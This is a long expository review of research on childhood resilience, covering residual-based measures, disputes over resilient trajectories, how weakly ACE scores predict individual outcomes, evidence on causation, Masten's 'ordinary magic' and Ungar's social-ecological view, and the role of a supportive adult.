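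These results are encouraging, but Cicchetti and Garmezy's warning about children who were never in much danger applies to both studies, because a child can have three risk factors in a home that is unhappy but not dangerous.

### Doing better than predicted

A pass mark treats two nearly identical children differently if one falls just below it. It also ignores how much each child has been through. Some researchers therefore use a continuous score. They predict each child's outcome from the adversity that child has faced, and subtract:

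resilience = actual outcome − outcome predicted from adversity

The residual, a child's actual score minus the score the model predicts, measures doing well by Rutter's relative definition. If the model predicts 40 for a severely maltreated child and 60 for a child with no adversity, and both score 50, the first child's residual is +10 and the second's is −10.

Subtraction removes only what the measured adversities predict. The residual still contains the effects of genes, good teachers and unmeasured adversities, along with any error in measuring the outcome. Cahill, Hager and Chandola (2022), in *The validity of the residuals approach to measuring resilience*, defend the method but accept that it defines resilience, in a sense, as "the sum of unmeasured sources of variance".

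They tested it on a British cohort of 14,694 children, using 15 kinds of adversity between ages 11 and 16 to predict the behavioural and emotional problems that mothers reported at 16. The adversities accounted for 9.1 per cent of the variance, the statistical measure of how much the children's scores differed. The size of the correlation between a residual and the original score is √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance explained. Here that gives

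√(1 − 0.091) = 0.95

so the "resilience" score ranks children almost exactly as the problem score does, in reverse. *Early adolescent perceived friendship quality aids affective and neural responses* reports an even higher correlation, 0.98, in a group of 62 young people.

This weakens Cahill and colleagues' case for the method. Their resilience score was higher in children who had an easy temperament, valued themselves and liked school, and it predicted fewer depressive symptoms at 18. But the unadjusted problem score would probably have shown much the same associations. The subtraction also makes the score slightly noisier. If measurement error accounts for 20 per cent of the original variance, removing the 9 per cent that adversity explains raises the share of error to 20/91, or 22 per cent.

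Dementia researchers use the same technique to find people whose minds are sharper than the damage to their brains would predict. *Resilience in Alzheimer's disease* compared ordinary residuals with a corrected version, and the two gave markedly different and sometimes opposite results.

Residuals cannot be used to count how many children are resilient. They average zero by construction, so a good share of any sample, often about half, will score above zero even if nearly all the children are doing badly.

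### The dispute over resilient trajectories

The popular claim that most people are resilient comes largely from research on adults. George Bonanno, a psychologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues studied how people fared before and after bereavement, divorce and unemployment. They used growth mixture models, which assume that a sample contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical path over time, and estimate the paths and how many people follow each one. The largest group was usually the one whose well-being stayed high and fairly flat, a pattern Bonanno called resilience.

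Infurna and Luthar (2016), in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought*, ran such models on the German survey that Bonanno's group had used. With what they described as the original settings, they too found that the flat path was the most common. When they dropped the assumptions that people vary equally around the path in every group and that everyone within a group changes at the same rate, the resilient group became the least common. Doré and Bolger put that group at 36 to 48 per cent in the new analysis, with the rest dipping and then recovering.

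The second assumption matters because some people dip further than others. If a model assumes that everyone in a group dips equally, it may place someone with a slight dip on the flat path rather than in a group that fell much further. If the model lets members of a group differ, one "recovery" group can include both slight and deep dips. *It's okay when you're not okay* (ASU News, 2018) reports that the flat path was the most common when researchers used the software's default settings.

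Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016), in *It's Not So Easy to Make Resilience Go Away*, replied that this was not a true replication because Infurna and Luthar had used different years, participants and settings. They also objected that the new models sorted people less clearly. Entropy measures how confidently a model assigns people to groups, with 1 meaning complete certainty, and for job loss it fell from 0.77 to 0.62. The new models also found no group with lasting grief, although 10 to 15 per cent of bereaved people usually suffer severely for years.

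The last objection is the most serious, because a model of bereavement that misses the people who never recover leaves out an important group. The entropy argument is weaker, because a model that forbids variation within groups tends to draw sharper boundaries whether or not the groups exist. Infurna and Luthar found that their own resilient and recovering groups might not be distinct, and Doré and Bolger ask whether such groups are real or only labels for stretches of a continuum. If they are labels, the size of the resilient group depends on where the researcher draws the line, as it does with a pass mark.

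Neither side's percentages apply directly to children raised in adversity. Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno accept that resilience may be uncommon when the stress is prolonged, and chronic poverty, neglect and repeated abuse are all prolonged.

Connon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The 12-year longitudinal impact of risk and resilience trajectories on adult health*, have since applied the same kind of model to 1,668 Australian adults, measuring their happiness, self-worth and sense of purpose. Of those with adverse childhood experiences, 66 per cent were on the higher of two well-being paths, compared with 85 per cent of those without. The 66 per cent is probably too high for survivors of adversity in general, because everyone in the study was healthy at the start, so people whom childhood adversity had already made ill were less likely to be included.

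### What "many children do well" can mean

There is good evidence that many maltreated children are coping in some part of their lives. In the child protection survey, about three-quarters of the younger children and of the adolescents were competent in at least one of three domains (behavioural, emotional and educational). Only 27 per cent of the younger children and 16 per cent of the adolescents were competent in all three. Competence in this survey mostly meant scoring in the normal range.

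A second meaning is that maltreated children do nearly as well as similar children who were not maltreated. Whether they do depends heavily on the standard used. In DuMont and colleagues' study, the maltreated group was about four-fifths as likely as the controls to meet a fairly lenient standard in adolescence. In a study by Cicchetti and Rogosch that Walsh and colleagues reviewed, 1.5 per cent of maltreated children and 10 per cent of the comparison group stayed in the high-functioning group for three years, so the maltreated children were less than one-sixth as likely to meet this stricter standard.

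These studies involved different children, but a similar contrast can arise even when the harm is identical. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and adversity lowers every child's score by half a standard deviation. If the cutoff for doing well is one standard deviation below the original average, the share of children who pass falls from 84 to 69 per cent, and development looks fairly robust. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above that average, the share falls from 16 to 7 per cent, and adversity seems to have prevented more than half of the successes.

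## How adversity adds up and how poorly it predicts one life

That example assumed that adversity harms every child by the same amount. Real children face very different amounts of adversity, which researchers usually measure by counting, as Werner did with risk factors on Kauai. The best-known count today is the ACE score. It uses a fixed list of about ten types of adverse childhood experience and counts how many of them a person has had. Health services in California, England and Wales have used it to look for patients who may need help.

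### The ACE score

The score comes from a study of adults in San Diego by Felitti, Anda and colleagues (1998), *Relationship of Childhood Abuse and Household Dysfunction*. They posted a questionnaire to 13,494 members of a health plan who had just had a medical check-up. About 70 per cent replied, and 8,056 gave complete answers about their childhoods. Seventeen questions covered seven categories: psychological, physical and sexual abuse; violence against the mother; and living with someone who abused alcohol or drugs, was mentally ill or suicidal, or went to prison. One "yes" was enough for a category to count, and the score was the number of categories that counted. Later versions added emotional neglect, physical neglect and parents' separation, for a total of ten.

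Just over half of these people had at least one category, and 6 per cent had four or more. Their problems as adults rose with the count:

| Categories | Depressed for two weeks or more in the past year | Ever attempted suicide | Considers self an alcoholic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 4.3% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 36.2% | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| 4 or more | 50.7% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

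Epidemiologists call this a dose-response relationship, because more of the exposure goes with more of the outcome. Smoking, drug use and severe obesity showed it too, though stroke and diabetes did not. Felitti and colleagues suggested that coping explains part of the link. People who grew up anxious or angry may smoke, drink or overeat for relief, and fall ill decades later.

The researchers counted categories of adversity because adversities tend to occur together. Of the people who reported psychological abuse, 93 per cent also reported at least one other category. A researcher who asked about only one type of abuse could therefore blame it for harm caused by other adversities.

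Many later studies found the same gradient. *The effect of multiple adverse childhood experiences on health* (Hughes, Bellis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 37 of them, with 253,719 participants, and used odds ratios to compare people with four or more ACEs to people with none. The odds of a problem are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. If half of one group and a fifth of another are depressed, the odds are 1 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4, although the risk is only 2.5 times as high. The pooled odds ratio was 1.52 for diabetes, 3.70 for anxiety, 4.40 for depression, 8.10 for violence towards others and 10.22 for problematic drug use. For suicide attempts it was 30.14, but five of the seven samples consisted of students, and the odds ratio for the other two was 12.53.

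All 37 studies relied on adults' memories of childhood. *Prospective Longitudinal Associations Between Adverse Childhood Experiences and Adult Mental Health Outcomes* (Thurston, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that measured adversity during childhood and found much smaller odds ratios: 1.61 for depression, 1.78 for anxiety and 2.26 for post-traumatic stress disorder. The two reviews are not directly comparable, because many of the newer estimates are for a single type of adversity, while the older ones compare four or more types with none. The studies in the newer review also measured adversity too differently for Thurston and colleagues to test whether it has a cumulative effect.

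The gradient also appears outside rich countries. *The association between adverse childhood experiences and mental disorders among adolescents* reports surveys that used a list of 13 adversities. In Kenya, 6 per cent of adolescents with no adversities had a mental disorder in the past year, compared with 26 per cent of those with four or more. In Vietnam, the figures were 2 and 17 per cent. Even so, about three-quarters of the Kenyan adolescents with four or more adversities had no disorder.

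### Testing the score on individuals

A doctor who uses the score on a patient needs to know whether high scorers do worse on average, and also how well the score distinguishes people who later have health problems from those who do not. Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues (2021) tested the second in *Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health*.

Their first cohort was E-Risk, a study of British twins born in 1994 and 1995. Researchers visited the children's homes four times between the ages of 5 and 12 and recorded nine types of adversity. At 18 the twins answered questions in private about depression, anxiety, self-harm, suicide attempts, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and alcohol and drug dependence. Of the 259 children with four or more ACEs, 146 (56 per cent) had at least one of these problems, compared with 216 (33 per cent) of the 659 children with none. Each additional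 type of adversity was associated with a 14 per cent higher risk. After adjusting for sex, family social class and the child's earlier mental health, the researchers still found a 10 per cent increase.

They measured prediction with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.0. The ACE score's AUC was 0.58 overall, ranging from 0.56 for anxiety to 0.66 for drug dependence. Results for physical health were similar. Among the heavily exposed children, 78 per cent had a problem such as obesity, asthma, poor sleep or daily smoking, compared with 55 per cent of the unexposed, and the AUC was 0.60.

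The second cohort was born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers recorded their adversities at seven assessments between ages 3 and 15, and assessed their health at 45. Each additional type of adversity was associated with a 17 per cent higher risk of a mental health problem, and the AUC was again 0.58. When Baldwin and colleagues replaced the childhood records with what the same people recalled at 38, the AUC rose to 0.63. Recalled adversity predicted suicide attempts better, with an AUC of 0.74, but the margin of error ran from 0.60 to 0.88.

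### How a clear gradient can predict so badly

In the E-Risk figures, the heavily exposed children had 1.7 times the risk of disorder of the unexposed, a gap of about 24 percentage points, which is a large difference for public health. But 113 of the 259 heavily exposed children, or 44 per cent, had no disorder. The unexposed group had more cases, 216 against 146, because it was much larger.

It helps to work out the AUC for these two groups alone, leaving aside the 1,091 children with one to three ACEs. Between them they contain 362 young people with a problem and 556 without. Draw one at random from each side and compare their scores:

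| The pair | Share of pairs | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with a problem had four or more ACEs | 32% | 32% |
| Only the one without a problem had four or more ACEs | 12% | 0% |
| Both had four or more, or both had none | 56% | 28%, by guessing |

The total is 60 per cent, an AUC of 0.60, so the score does little better than guessing even in a comparison of only the two ends of the scale. In most pairs, both people come from the same group, so the score cannot separate them.

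The AUC also converts into an effect size. If the scores of people with and without a problem follow two bell curves of equal width, then

d = √2 × z(0.58) = 1.414 × 0.202 = 0.29

where z(0.58) is the point on a standard bell curve with 58 per cent of the values below it. (ACE scores bunch at zero, so the conversion is rough.) An effect of this size means that the average person with a problem has a higher score than about 61 per cent of people without one, and that the two curves overlap by almost 90 per cent.

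The average for a large group is stable because everything else that affects mental health, such as genes, friends, schools and luck, largely evens out across hundreds of children. Adversity affects a child's odds of mental health problems, but these other influences don't even out for a single child and can easily move the odds further in either direction.

Measuring only direct, severe adversities does not improve prediction. In *Predicting Mental Health Risk from Early-Life Adversity*, Johnson, Parker and Wade (2026) used a national survey of 7,608 Canadian adults that asked about six experiences of violence and sexual abuse before the age of 16. The AUC was 0.62 for anxiety disorders, 0.63 for substance use disorders, 0.64 for mood disorders and 0.67 for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, close to the 0.63 for recalled adversity in Dunedin. Participants reported their childhoods and their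 current disorders in the same survey, so distress may have affected their memories and raised these figures.

Doctors often treat four or more ACEs as high risk. Applied to anxiety disorders in 1,000 Canadians, that cut-off would give roughly these results:

| | Four or more | Fewer than four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder in the past year | 16 | 82 | 98 |
| No anxiety disorder | 54 | 848 | 902 |
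| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The cut-off misses 82 of the 98 people with a disorder, and 54 of the 70 people it picks out do not have one. A doctor learns almost nothing new from a low score, because 91 per cent of low scorers have no anxiety disorder, compared with 90 per cent of Canadians in general. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a low score may help to rule out poor mental health. Lowering the cut-off to a single adversity would catch 62 per cent of people with anxiety disorders but flag nearly half the population.

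Meehan, Lewis and Danese (2026), in *Debate*, conclude that health services should not screen widely for ACEs with the current questionnaires. They note that the cut-off of four was largely an ad hoc choice in the original study, and that the questionnaire was not designed to predict an individual's outcomes.

### What the count leaves out

An ACE score records how many types of adversity a person experienced, but not how severe they were, when they happened or how long they lasted. The original questions on sexual abuse covered whether an adult had *ever* touched the respondent sexually or had intercourse with them, so a single incident of touching and years of rape each add one point.

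The score also gives every type of adversity the same weight. Meehan and colleagues describe two children who both score 4. One has suffered emotional, physical and sexual abuse and physical neglect. The other has divorced parents and has lived with relatives who were mentally ill, abused drugs or went to prison. The evidence suggests that these children are not in equal danger. Thurston and colleagues found that adversities involving violence or maltreatment were more strongly associated with adult depression than household problems were. Most versions of the list also omit bullying, poverty, discrimination and neighbourhood violence, and none of the usual questionnaires covers anything that might have helped the child.

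Some researchers group people by the pattern of their adversities instead of counting them. *Latent Classes of Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACEs) and Adult Substance-use Problems* (Herberholz, Wolchok and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier American study in which more than a third of people in the class with the most adversity still had few psychiatric diagnoses or none. Grouping by pattern may improve on counting, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. A fuller record of severity and timing might predict better, but the E-Risk and Dunedin studies tested only the simple score.

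### Records and recollections

People's later reports of childhood maltreatment often don't match records made at the time. Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues (2019), in *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment*, compared the two across 16 studies with 25,471 participants. In the seven studies that used a broad measure of maltreatment, 52 per cent of the people with a childhood record of it did not report it later, and 56 per cent of those who reported it had no matching record.

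The two methods agreed about 76 per cent of people, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each method identified 20 people in every 100 as maltreated and their results were unrelated, they would still agree about 68 per cent of the time, mostly on who had not been maltreated. Researchers therefore use kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.19 across the 16 studies and was 0.31 in Dunedin, where the researchers compared full ACE scores.

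Neither records nor adults' later reports reliably show what happened in childhood. Records miss hidden abuse, so a memory without a record is not necessarily false. Some adults prefer not to say what happened or were too young to remember it, and only 23 per cent of people with recorded neglect reported it later.

How researchers ask adults about childhood abuse affects how well the answers match earlier records. Nivison, Filetti and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited*, compared records from birth to age 17 with long interviews about childhood relationships that members of a Minnesota cohort had given at 19 and 26. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.56. This is one cohort, but the result suggests that part of the usual disagreement between recalled and recorded abuse comes from brief questionnaires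 and not from memory itself.

The mismatch affects estimates of how often people overcome adversity. If people who are doing well are less likely to report abuse, a study based on recollections, such as the one on the Isle of Wight, misses some of the most resilient people and underestimates the share who do well.

### How much of the link is cause

Even a perfect record of adversity would not show that adversity caused later problems, since genes and poverty could explain part of the link. *Gene–environment correlations and causal effects of childhood maltreatment* gives the example of a parent with a mental illness, who is more likely to maltreat a child and may also pass on a genetic tendency to illness.

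*Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems* (Baldwin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 34 studies, with 54,646 participants, that used designs meant to remove such influences. Some compared twins or siblings. Identical twins share their genes and their home, so if the twin who suffered more maltreatment also has more problems, neither genes nor a shared home can explain the difference. Others followed the same children over time and checked whether their mental health worsened when maltreatment increased. A third group compared maltreated children with others whose measured background, such as family income, was similar. The review also included natural experiments, in which politics rather than the family exposed children to harm, as when Romanian government policy filled the country's orphanages with abandoned babies.

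Maltreated people had more mental health problems than others, with an effect size of 0.56 before these controls and 0.31 after them, a 45 per cent reduction. At 0.56, the average maltreated person has more problems than about 71 per cent of other people. At 0.31, the figure is about 62 per cent, and it would be 50 if maltreatment had no effect. The estimates were broadly similar across the designs, which is reassuring because each design has a different weakness. They were larger for emotional abuse and for neglect in institutions, but the emotional abuse result rests on three studies and the neglect result on a single cohort.

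The true effect could be smaller or larger than 0.31. Most of the twin and sibling studies relied on people's own accounts, so a depressed twin may have remembered more adversity, which would inflate the estimate. But a child who watches a twin being beaten may also suffer, and comparing the two then understates the harm.

In E-Risk, 146 of the 259 heavily exposed children had a disorder. If they had become ill at the same rate as the unexposed children, about 85 would have had one, or 61 fewer. If the 45 per cent reduction applied to these children too, adversity itself would account for a little over 30 of those 61 cases, and genes, poverty and other background influences would account for the rest. This estimate is rough because the review dealt mainly with maltreatment, while the E-Risk score also counts events such as divorce.

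### Why weak prediction is not proof of robustness

An AUC of 0.58 is evidence against fatalism, because it means nobody can foresee a disorder from a child's score of 4. But it doesn't show that children are robust or that adversity does little, because it measures only how well the score sorts people. A crude score can sort people badly even when some of them have suffered great harm.

In E-Risk, 56 per cent of children with four or more ACEs had a disorder at 18, compared with 33 per cent of unexposed children. If we assume for simplicity that adversity caused the whole difference, it could have raised every child's risk from 33 to 56 per cent, or it could have left 60 of every 100 children at 33 per cent and raised the other 40 to 90 per cent. The second case also gives 56 cases per 100 children, about 20 among the 60 and 36 among the 40. The gradient and the AUC would be identical, because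 all 100 children have scores in the same group. But in the second case adversity would have severely harmed two children in five. That could happen because their abuse was far worse, or because some children react more strongly than others to the same treatment.

A child without a disorder may still have been harmed. The 44 per cent without a mental health problem at 18 had been shown to be doing well in only that one domain. Those who were thriving may also have had help. An ACE score does not count such help, so a child whose grandmother took over when things got bad can have the same score as a child who had nobody.

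## Whether resilience comes from common or rare resources

Ann Masten's work is largely about help that an ACE score doesn't measure. She uses the phrase "ordinary magic" to claim that children can do well despite adversity if they have the ordinary resources that most children have. The phrase is easily misread as a promise that most children will be fine regardless.

### The ordinary magic argument

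The argument starts from Masten's 2001 observation that, in studies of children facing poverty, divorce, violence and parental illness, the same few advantages kept distinguishing those who did well. These children had ties to competent, caring adults in the family or community. They could think well and control their own behaviour, had a good opinion of themselves, and wanted to be effective in the world. In the 2025 edition of her book, Masten calls these advantages the "short list" and also mentions hope and supportive schools.

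She argues that because the same factors help against such different dangers, they probably reflect basic systems that evolved for getting through life in general. These include attachment to caregivers, learning and problem-solving, self-regulation (control of attention, impulses and emotions), pleasure in mastering things, and the support of families, communities and cultures.

Self-regulation shows how such a system can help without being designed for any particular danger. Preschoolers who can control their attention and impulses find it easier to learn, make friends and get on with teachers. Those friends and teachers are then available to help if life at home gets worse. A child who lacks this control can have trouble in all three areas, and each problem makes the others harder to fix.

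If Masten is right, the most serious dangers are those that damage the systems that normally help children adapt, for instance by harming the brain or depriving a child of any caregiver, as happened in Romania's orphanages. She accepts that some children succeed through rare talent or luck, but thinks they are exceptions.

### Evidence from Project Competence

Much of Masten's own evidence comes from the 205 Minneapolis pupils in Project Competence. When the study began in 1977–78, they were in third to sixth grade at two schools chosen to represent the city's public schools. Masten and Powell stress in Luthar's collection that this was not a high-risk sample. The researchers could therefore compare children with all levels of adversity, but they had fewer children from the worst homes than a study of abuse cases would. About 90 per cent of the pupils were still taking part after 20 years.

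Parents, teachers, classmates and the children themselves described the children's schoolwork, conduct and friendships. To measure adversity, the researchers charted the events of each child's life, and clinicians rated the charts for severity. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning catastrophic, according to Masten's slides for the Melissa Institute (2015). The researchers separated events that a child might have caused, such as being expelled, from events such as a parent's death, so that they would not count bad behaviour as adversity and then find that adversity predicted bad behaviour.

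They analysed the results in two ways. In the variable-focused analysis, they estimated how strongly adversity and each resource predicted competence across the whole sample. Parenting, intellectual ability and the family's social and economic position all predicted competence. Adversity often added little to the prediction once they accounted for these resources.

The person-focused analysis in *Competence in the context of adversity* (Masten, Hubbard and colleagues, 1999) compared three groups of adolescents. The resilient group was average or better in all three areas despite severe adversity, the competent group did equally well but had faced little adversity, and the "maladaptive" group was doing badly after similarly severe adversity. The resilient adolescents resembled the competent ones in intellectual ability, quality of parenting and opinion of themselves. The combination of measures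 that best separated the groups readily distinguished the maladaptive adolescents from the others, but did not distinguish the resilient adolescents from the competent ones.

This is good evidence for ordinary magic. If children needed something exceptional to overcome adversity, the resilient group should have had more of it than peers who had never needed it. But the groups were small, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. With 40 people in each of two groups, for example, researchers would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in ten.

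The same comparison also supports the case for rarity. The resilient adolescents generally had both good parents and capable minds. Masten and Tellegen (2012), in *Resilience in developmental psychopathology*, report that the maladaptive young people tended to bring further stressful events on themselves and often faced high adversity with few resources of either kind, though such resources were ordinary in the Minneapolis schools.

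Some of those who struggled as adolescents began to do well as they entered adulthood. These "late bloomers" suggest that the basic systems can still respond in a person's twenties, but they seem to have been a minority. *Resources and resilience in the transition to adulthood*, a 2004 report on 173 of the original participants, found striking continuity in competence over these years. Late recovery was much more common on Kauai, though Werner defined trouble differently.

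### Resources that help every child

If the resources behind resilience are ordinary, they should also help children with easy lives. The Christchurch Health and Development Study, which enrolled 1,265 babies born in the New Zealand city in 1977, supports this. David Fergusson and John Horwood found that most factors associated with good outcomes after high adversity also benefited children who had faced little. These factors were promotive, meaning they had main effects, rather than protective in the strict sense.

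Masten describes an earlier analysis of the same cohort, in which Fergusson and Michael Lynskey scored families on 39 risk factors. The adolescents who avoided crime, drugs and school problems despite a high score had higher IQs and fewer troublesome friends than the rest of the high-risk group. They had also faced less adversity, which explained part of their apparent resilience.

Main effects suggest that resilience need not depend on a special mechanism activated by danger. In the earlier promotive example, a child with an adversity of 4 scored 40 without the resource and 50 with it. A second resource of the same strength would raise the score to 60, equal to that of a child with no adversity and no resources. Masten calls this a compensatory effect, in which enough advantages can offset adversity.

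But main effects also limit how robust development can be, because the resources offset the harm of adversity without preventing any of it. In that example, every child still loses 5 points for each unit of adversity, however many resources the child has. The two resources that brought the burdened child up to 60 would have brought a child who faced no adversity up to 80.

Researchers may have missed some truly protective factors because of their methods. Masten compares one kind to a car's airbag, which does nothing until there is a crash. An aunt who takes a child in during a crisis is protective in this sense, but a questionnaire about everyday family support may not record her help. Good parents also prevent adversity, for example by avoiding dangerous neighbourhoods. Children spared adversity in this way don't enter the high-adversity group, so a study of that group misses this benefit.

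### How little any one resource explains

Fritz, de Graaff and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Amenable Resilience Factors*, looked for resources that matter specifically after adversity. They screened 1,969 records for studies that measured adversity and a changeable resource before measuring mental health at an average age of 13 to 24. They kept the 22 studies that also tested for an interaction between adversity and the resource or for mediation. A mediator is a step through which adversity does harm, as when family conflict reduces parents' support and the lack of support makes a child depressed.

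Of the 42 resources in these studies, 20 had some supporting evidence, but only positive parenting and support from the immediate family had evidence from more than one study. For each of these two, one study found an interaction and another found mediation, so no interaction in the review had been confirmed by a second study of the same resource.

The individual results were also inconsistent. Among 332 Israeli adolescents exposed to rocket attacks, family support weakened the link between the attacks and later depression and serious violence, but not the link with anxiety. Support from friends and school did not have this effect. Masten's 2001 review describes good parenting as protective against antisocial behaviour, but Fritz and colleagues include a study of 189 young Americans, by Masten and others, in which good parenting did not weaken the link between adversity and conduct problems.

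These findings count against the idea that researchers have found a set of special resources that rescue children from adversity. They do not contradict ordinary magic, because Fritz and colleagues deliberately left out resources that had only been shown to help everyone. The evidence for those general benefits is broader and more consistent.

General advantages can still be weak one at a time. George Bonanno has made this point about adults facing loss or trauma: many things are associated with resilience, but each explains only a small part of who will be resilient. Several weak predictors can add up to a strong one, but only if they are not all measuring much the same thing. Suppose that *k* resources each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and a correlation of *c* with one another. Together they explain this share of the variance:

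R² = k × r² / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

If ten resources each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, each alone explains 4 per cent of the variance. Together they explain 40 per cent if they are unrelated to one another, but only 11 per cent (0.4 / 3.7) if the correlation between them is 0.3. Resources in real families tend to go together, so a long list of helpful factors may explain much less than its length suggests. Only eight of the 22 studies that Fritz and colleagues reviewed took even one other resource into account, and in one of them a negative style of thinking stopped mattering once the researcher allowed for insecure attachment.

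### When adversity takes the resources away

Masten wrote in 2001 that there was very little evidence that severe adversity causes major or lasting harm unless it compromises systems such as thinking and parenting. This is a large exception, because one of the main ways adversity harms children is by damaging the parenting they receive.

Rand Conger, Glen Elder and their colleagues studied this in the American Midwest during the farm crisis. Losing money affected parents' moods and how they treated each other, which made them less effective parents, and their adolescent children did worse as a result. A researcher who adjusts for parenting in such a study removes part of the harm that adversity did. Here is an example with invented numbers, in standard deviations:

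- Each unit of adversity lowers the quality of parenting by 0.5.
- Each unit of parenting quality raises the child's outcome by 0.4.
- Each unit of adversity also lowers the outcome directly by 0.1.

The total effect of adversity is −0.1 + (−0.5 × 0.4) = −0.3. A researcher who adjusts for parenting sees only the −0.1 and may conclude that adversity hardly matters. This may partly explain why life events predicted so little in the variable-focused studies. It cannot fully explain it, because parenting also differs between families for reasons unrelated to adversity.

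Other evidence also links adversity to a lack of resources. In a British study of 771 young people that Fritz and colleagues reviewed, low family support accounted for part of the link between family adversity and depressive symptoms. A meta-analysis by Morgan, Chang and colleagues (2021) states its main result in its title, *Adverse Childhood Experiences Are Associated with Reduced Psychological Resilience in Youth*. This association does not prove that adversity reduced young people's resilience, because those who already had fewer resources may have been more exposed to adversity.

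Resources tend to cluster, so many children can have none even when each resource is common. Suppose that 60 per cent of children in severe adversity have a caring adult, 60 per cent have a good school and 60 per cent have good self-control. If these were unrelated, only 6 per cent of the children would have none of the three, but if they always occurred together, 40 per cent would have none.

Among the homeless children Masten and Powell describe, those with few other risk factors often behaved much better than those with many. The children with few risk factors frequently had better parenting or a better-off family, so even in a homeless shelter, some children had ordinary resources that others lacked.

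### Ungar's case for starting with the surroundings

Michael Ungar, a social work researcher at Dalhousie University in Canada, thinks the field has paid too much attention to the child. In *The Social Ecology of Resilience* (2011), he argues that where risk is high, resilience depends less on the child's own qualities than on whether useful resources are available, within reach and meaningful in the child's culture. Even a talent or a sense of humour helps only if the people around the child give the child some use for it. He would therefore study the surroundings first, then how the child and the surroundings affect each other, and then the child's traits.

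On culture, Ungar argues that a resource outsiders disapprove of may be the best one available. Where there is no decent school, a child who works may gain respect and a role in the family. Some young people join a gang because nothing else keeps them safe. A researcher with a fixed list of good outcomes would count both as failures. Taking away the job or the gang without offering something better could leave a child worse off, though this does not mean that child labour or gangs are good for children.

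The same resource can also have different effects in different homes. Ungar cites a study of 1,285 pairs of American children and adults. Having more adults in the home was associated with better adjustment in two-parent families but worse adjustment in one-parent families. The one-parent families with extra adults in the home were poorer and supervised their children less, and the researchers suggested that these problems cancelled out the benefit of the extra adults.

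Ungar's evidence that surroundings matter more than traits is less convincing. He notes that child-focused theories have explained less than half of the variation in good outcomes, but the rest includes chance and measurement error as well as surroundings. He relies partly on a study of neighbourhoods in Denver and Chicago, where differences between neighbourhoods accounted for 9 to 27 per cent of the variation in young people's success. The researchers called the practical advantage of living in a better neighbourhood "quite modest". Individual characteristics explained more, though these included family income and structure, which Ungar can reasonably count as part of a child's surroundings.

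Ungar and Masten disagree less than it first appears. Ungar describes his approach as compatible with Masten's distinction between resiliency, a trait, and resilience, a process. In her 2025 book, Masten lists his definition of resilience alongside others that treat it as a matter of whole systems, and says a child's resilience depends on families, communities and societies. They still differ in emphasis. Masten is struck by how similar the short list is across countries, while Ungar is more interested in how the meaning of each item varies. Both can be right, because children everywhere may need a competent adult, but that adult may be a parent in one place and an older cousin or employer in another.

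Ungar's question about access matters because a resource can be common in the population and still be missing from a particular child's life. Project Competence supports the view that resilient children use common resources, but its sample was not high-risk, so it cannot show how many children in the worst circumstances have them. Masten acknowledged in 2001 that children facing the greatest adversities too often "do not have the protections afforded by basic resources". Even if most children in a city have a loving parent, a boy whose only parent beats him does not benefit unless a relative, neighbour or teacher can take on some of a parent's role.

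## What one stable, caring adult contributes

The best-known claim in resilience research is that children who overcome adversity have at least one adult who stands by them. Helping a child could be fairly simple if one such adult is enough, but the studies behind the claim mostly looked at children who did well. They provide less evidence about how many struggling children also had such an adult.

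### From Kauai to "every child"

Werner wrote in 1993 that the resilient children on Kauai "all had at least one person in their lives who accepted them unconditionally", whatever their temperament, looks or intelligence. She thought the child had to feel special to that person. Some of the troubled teenagers who later recovered first came to think well of themselves in a relationship with a spouse or partner.

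The National Scientific Council on the Developing Child, a group of researchers based at Harvard, made the claim more general in *Supportive Relationships and Active Skill-Building Strengthen the Foundations of Resilience* (2015). The Council wrote that "the single most common finding" about children who do well despite poverty, violence, neglect or a parent's illness is that they have had at least one stable and committed relationship with a supportive adult. A Harvard Graduate School of Education article about the paper went further and applied this to "every child who winds up doing well".

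The article's version is a much stronger claim than the Council's, because a finding can appear in more studies than any other and still have many exceptions. The Council also thought that neither a child's own qualities nor a good environment was likely to be enough alone for children under prolonged, severe stress. Its list of helpful factors includes a sense of control over one's life, self-regulation, and a supportive faith or cultural tradition. The Council adds that extreme adversity, such as genocide or famine, nearly always does some harm, even to children with supportive relationships.

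### How an adult might help

The Council's main explanation is biological. A threat makes a child's body release stress hormones, which help in the short term. In a healthy response, the body's activation rises sharply and soon falls, and a responsive adult helps bring it down. Without that help, the response may stay on or keep restarting, which over time wears on the developing brain, the heart, the immune system and the metabolism. The Council calls this "toxic stress", and calls the same hardship "tolerable" when an adult's help lets the body recover. A baby's body responds to the lack of a responsive caregiver as it would to a threat, so neglect can cause severe stress even if nobody hurts the child. A child who gets through manageable difficulties with an adult's help also gradually reacts less strongly to similar ones.

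Other explanations are psychological. A child whose parents are hostile or absent has little reason to trust people or to feel worth caring about, and an adult who accepts the child gives the child a reason to do both. Werner thought self-esteem grew mostly through relationships like this, and also through real responsibilities, such as looking after younger siblings. Adults can also be models. A boy with a violent father may learn from an uncle how a man can handle an argument without violence, and a girl may learn from a teacher how to plan for college.

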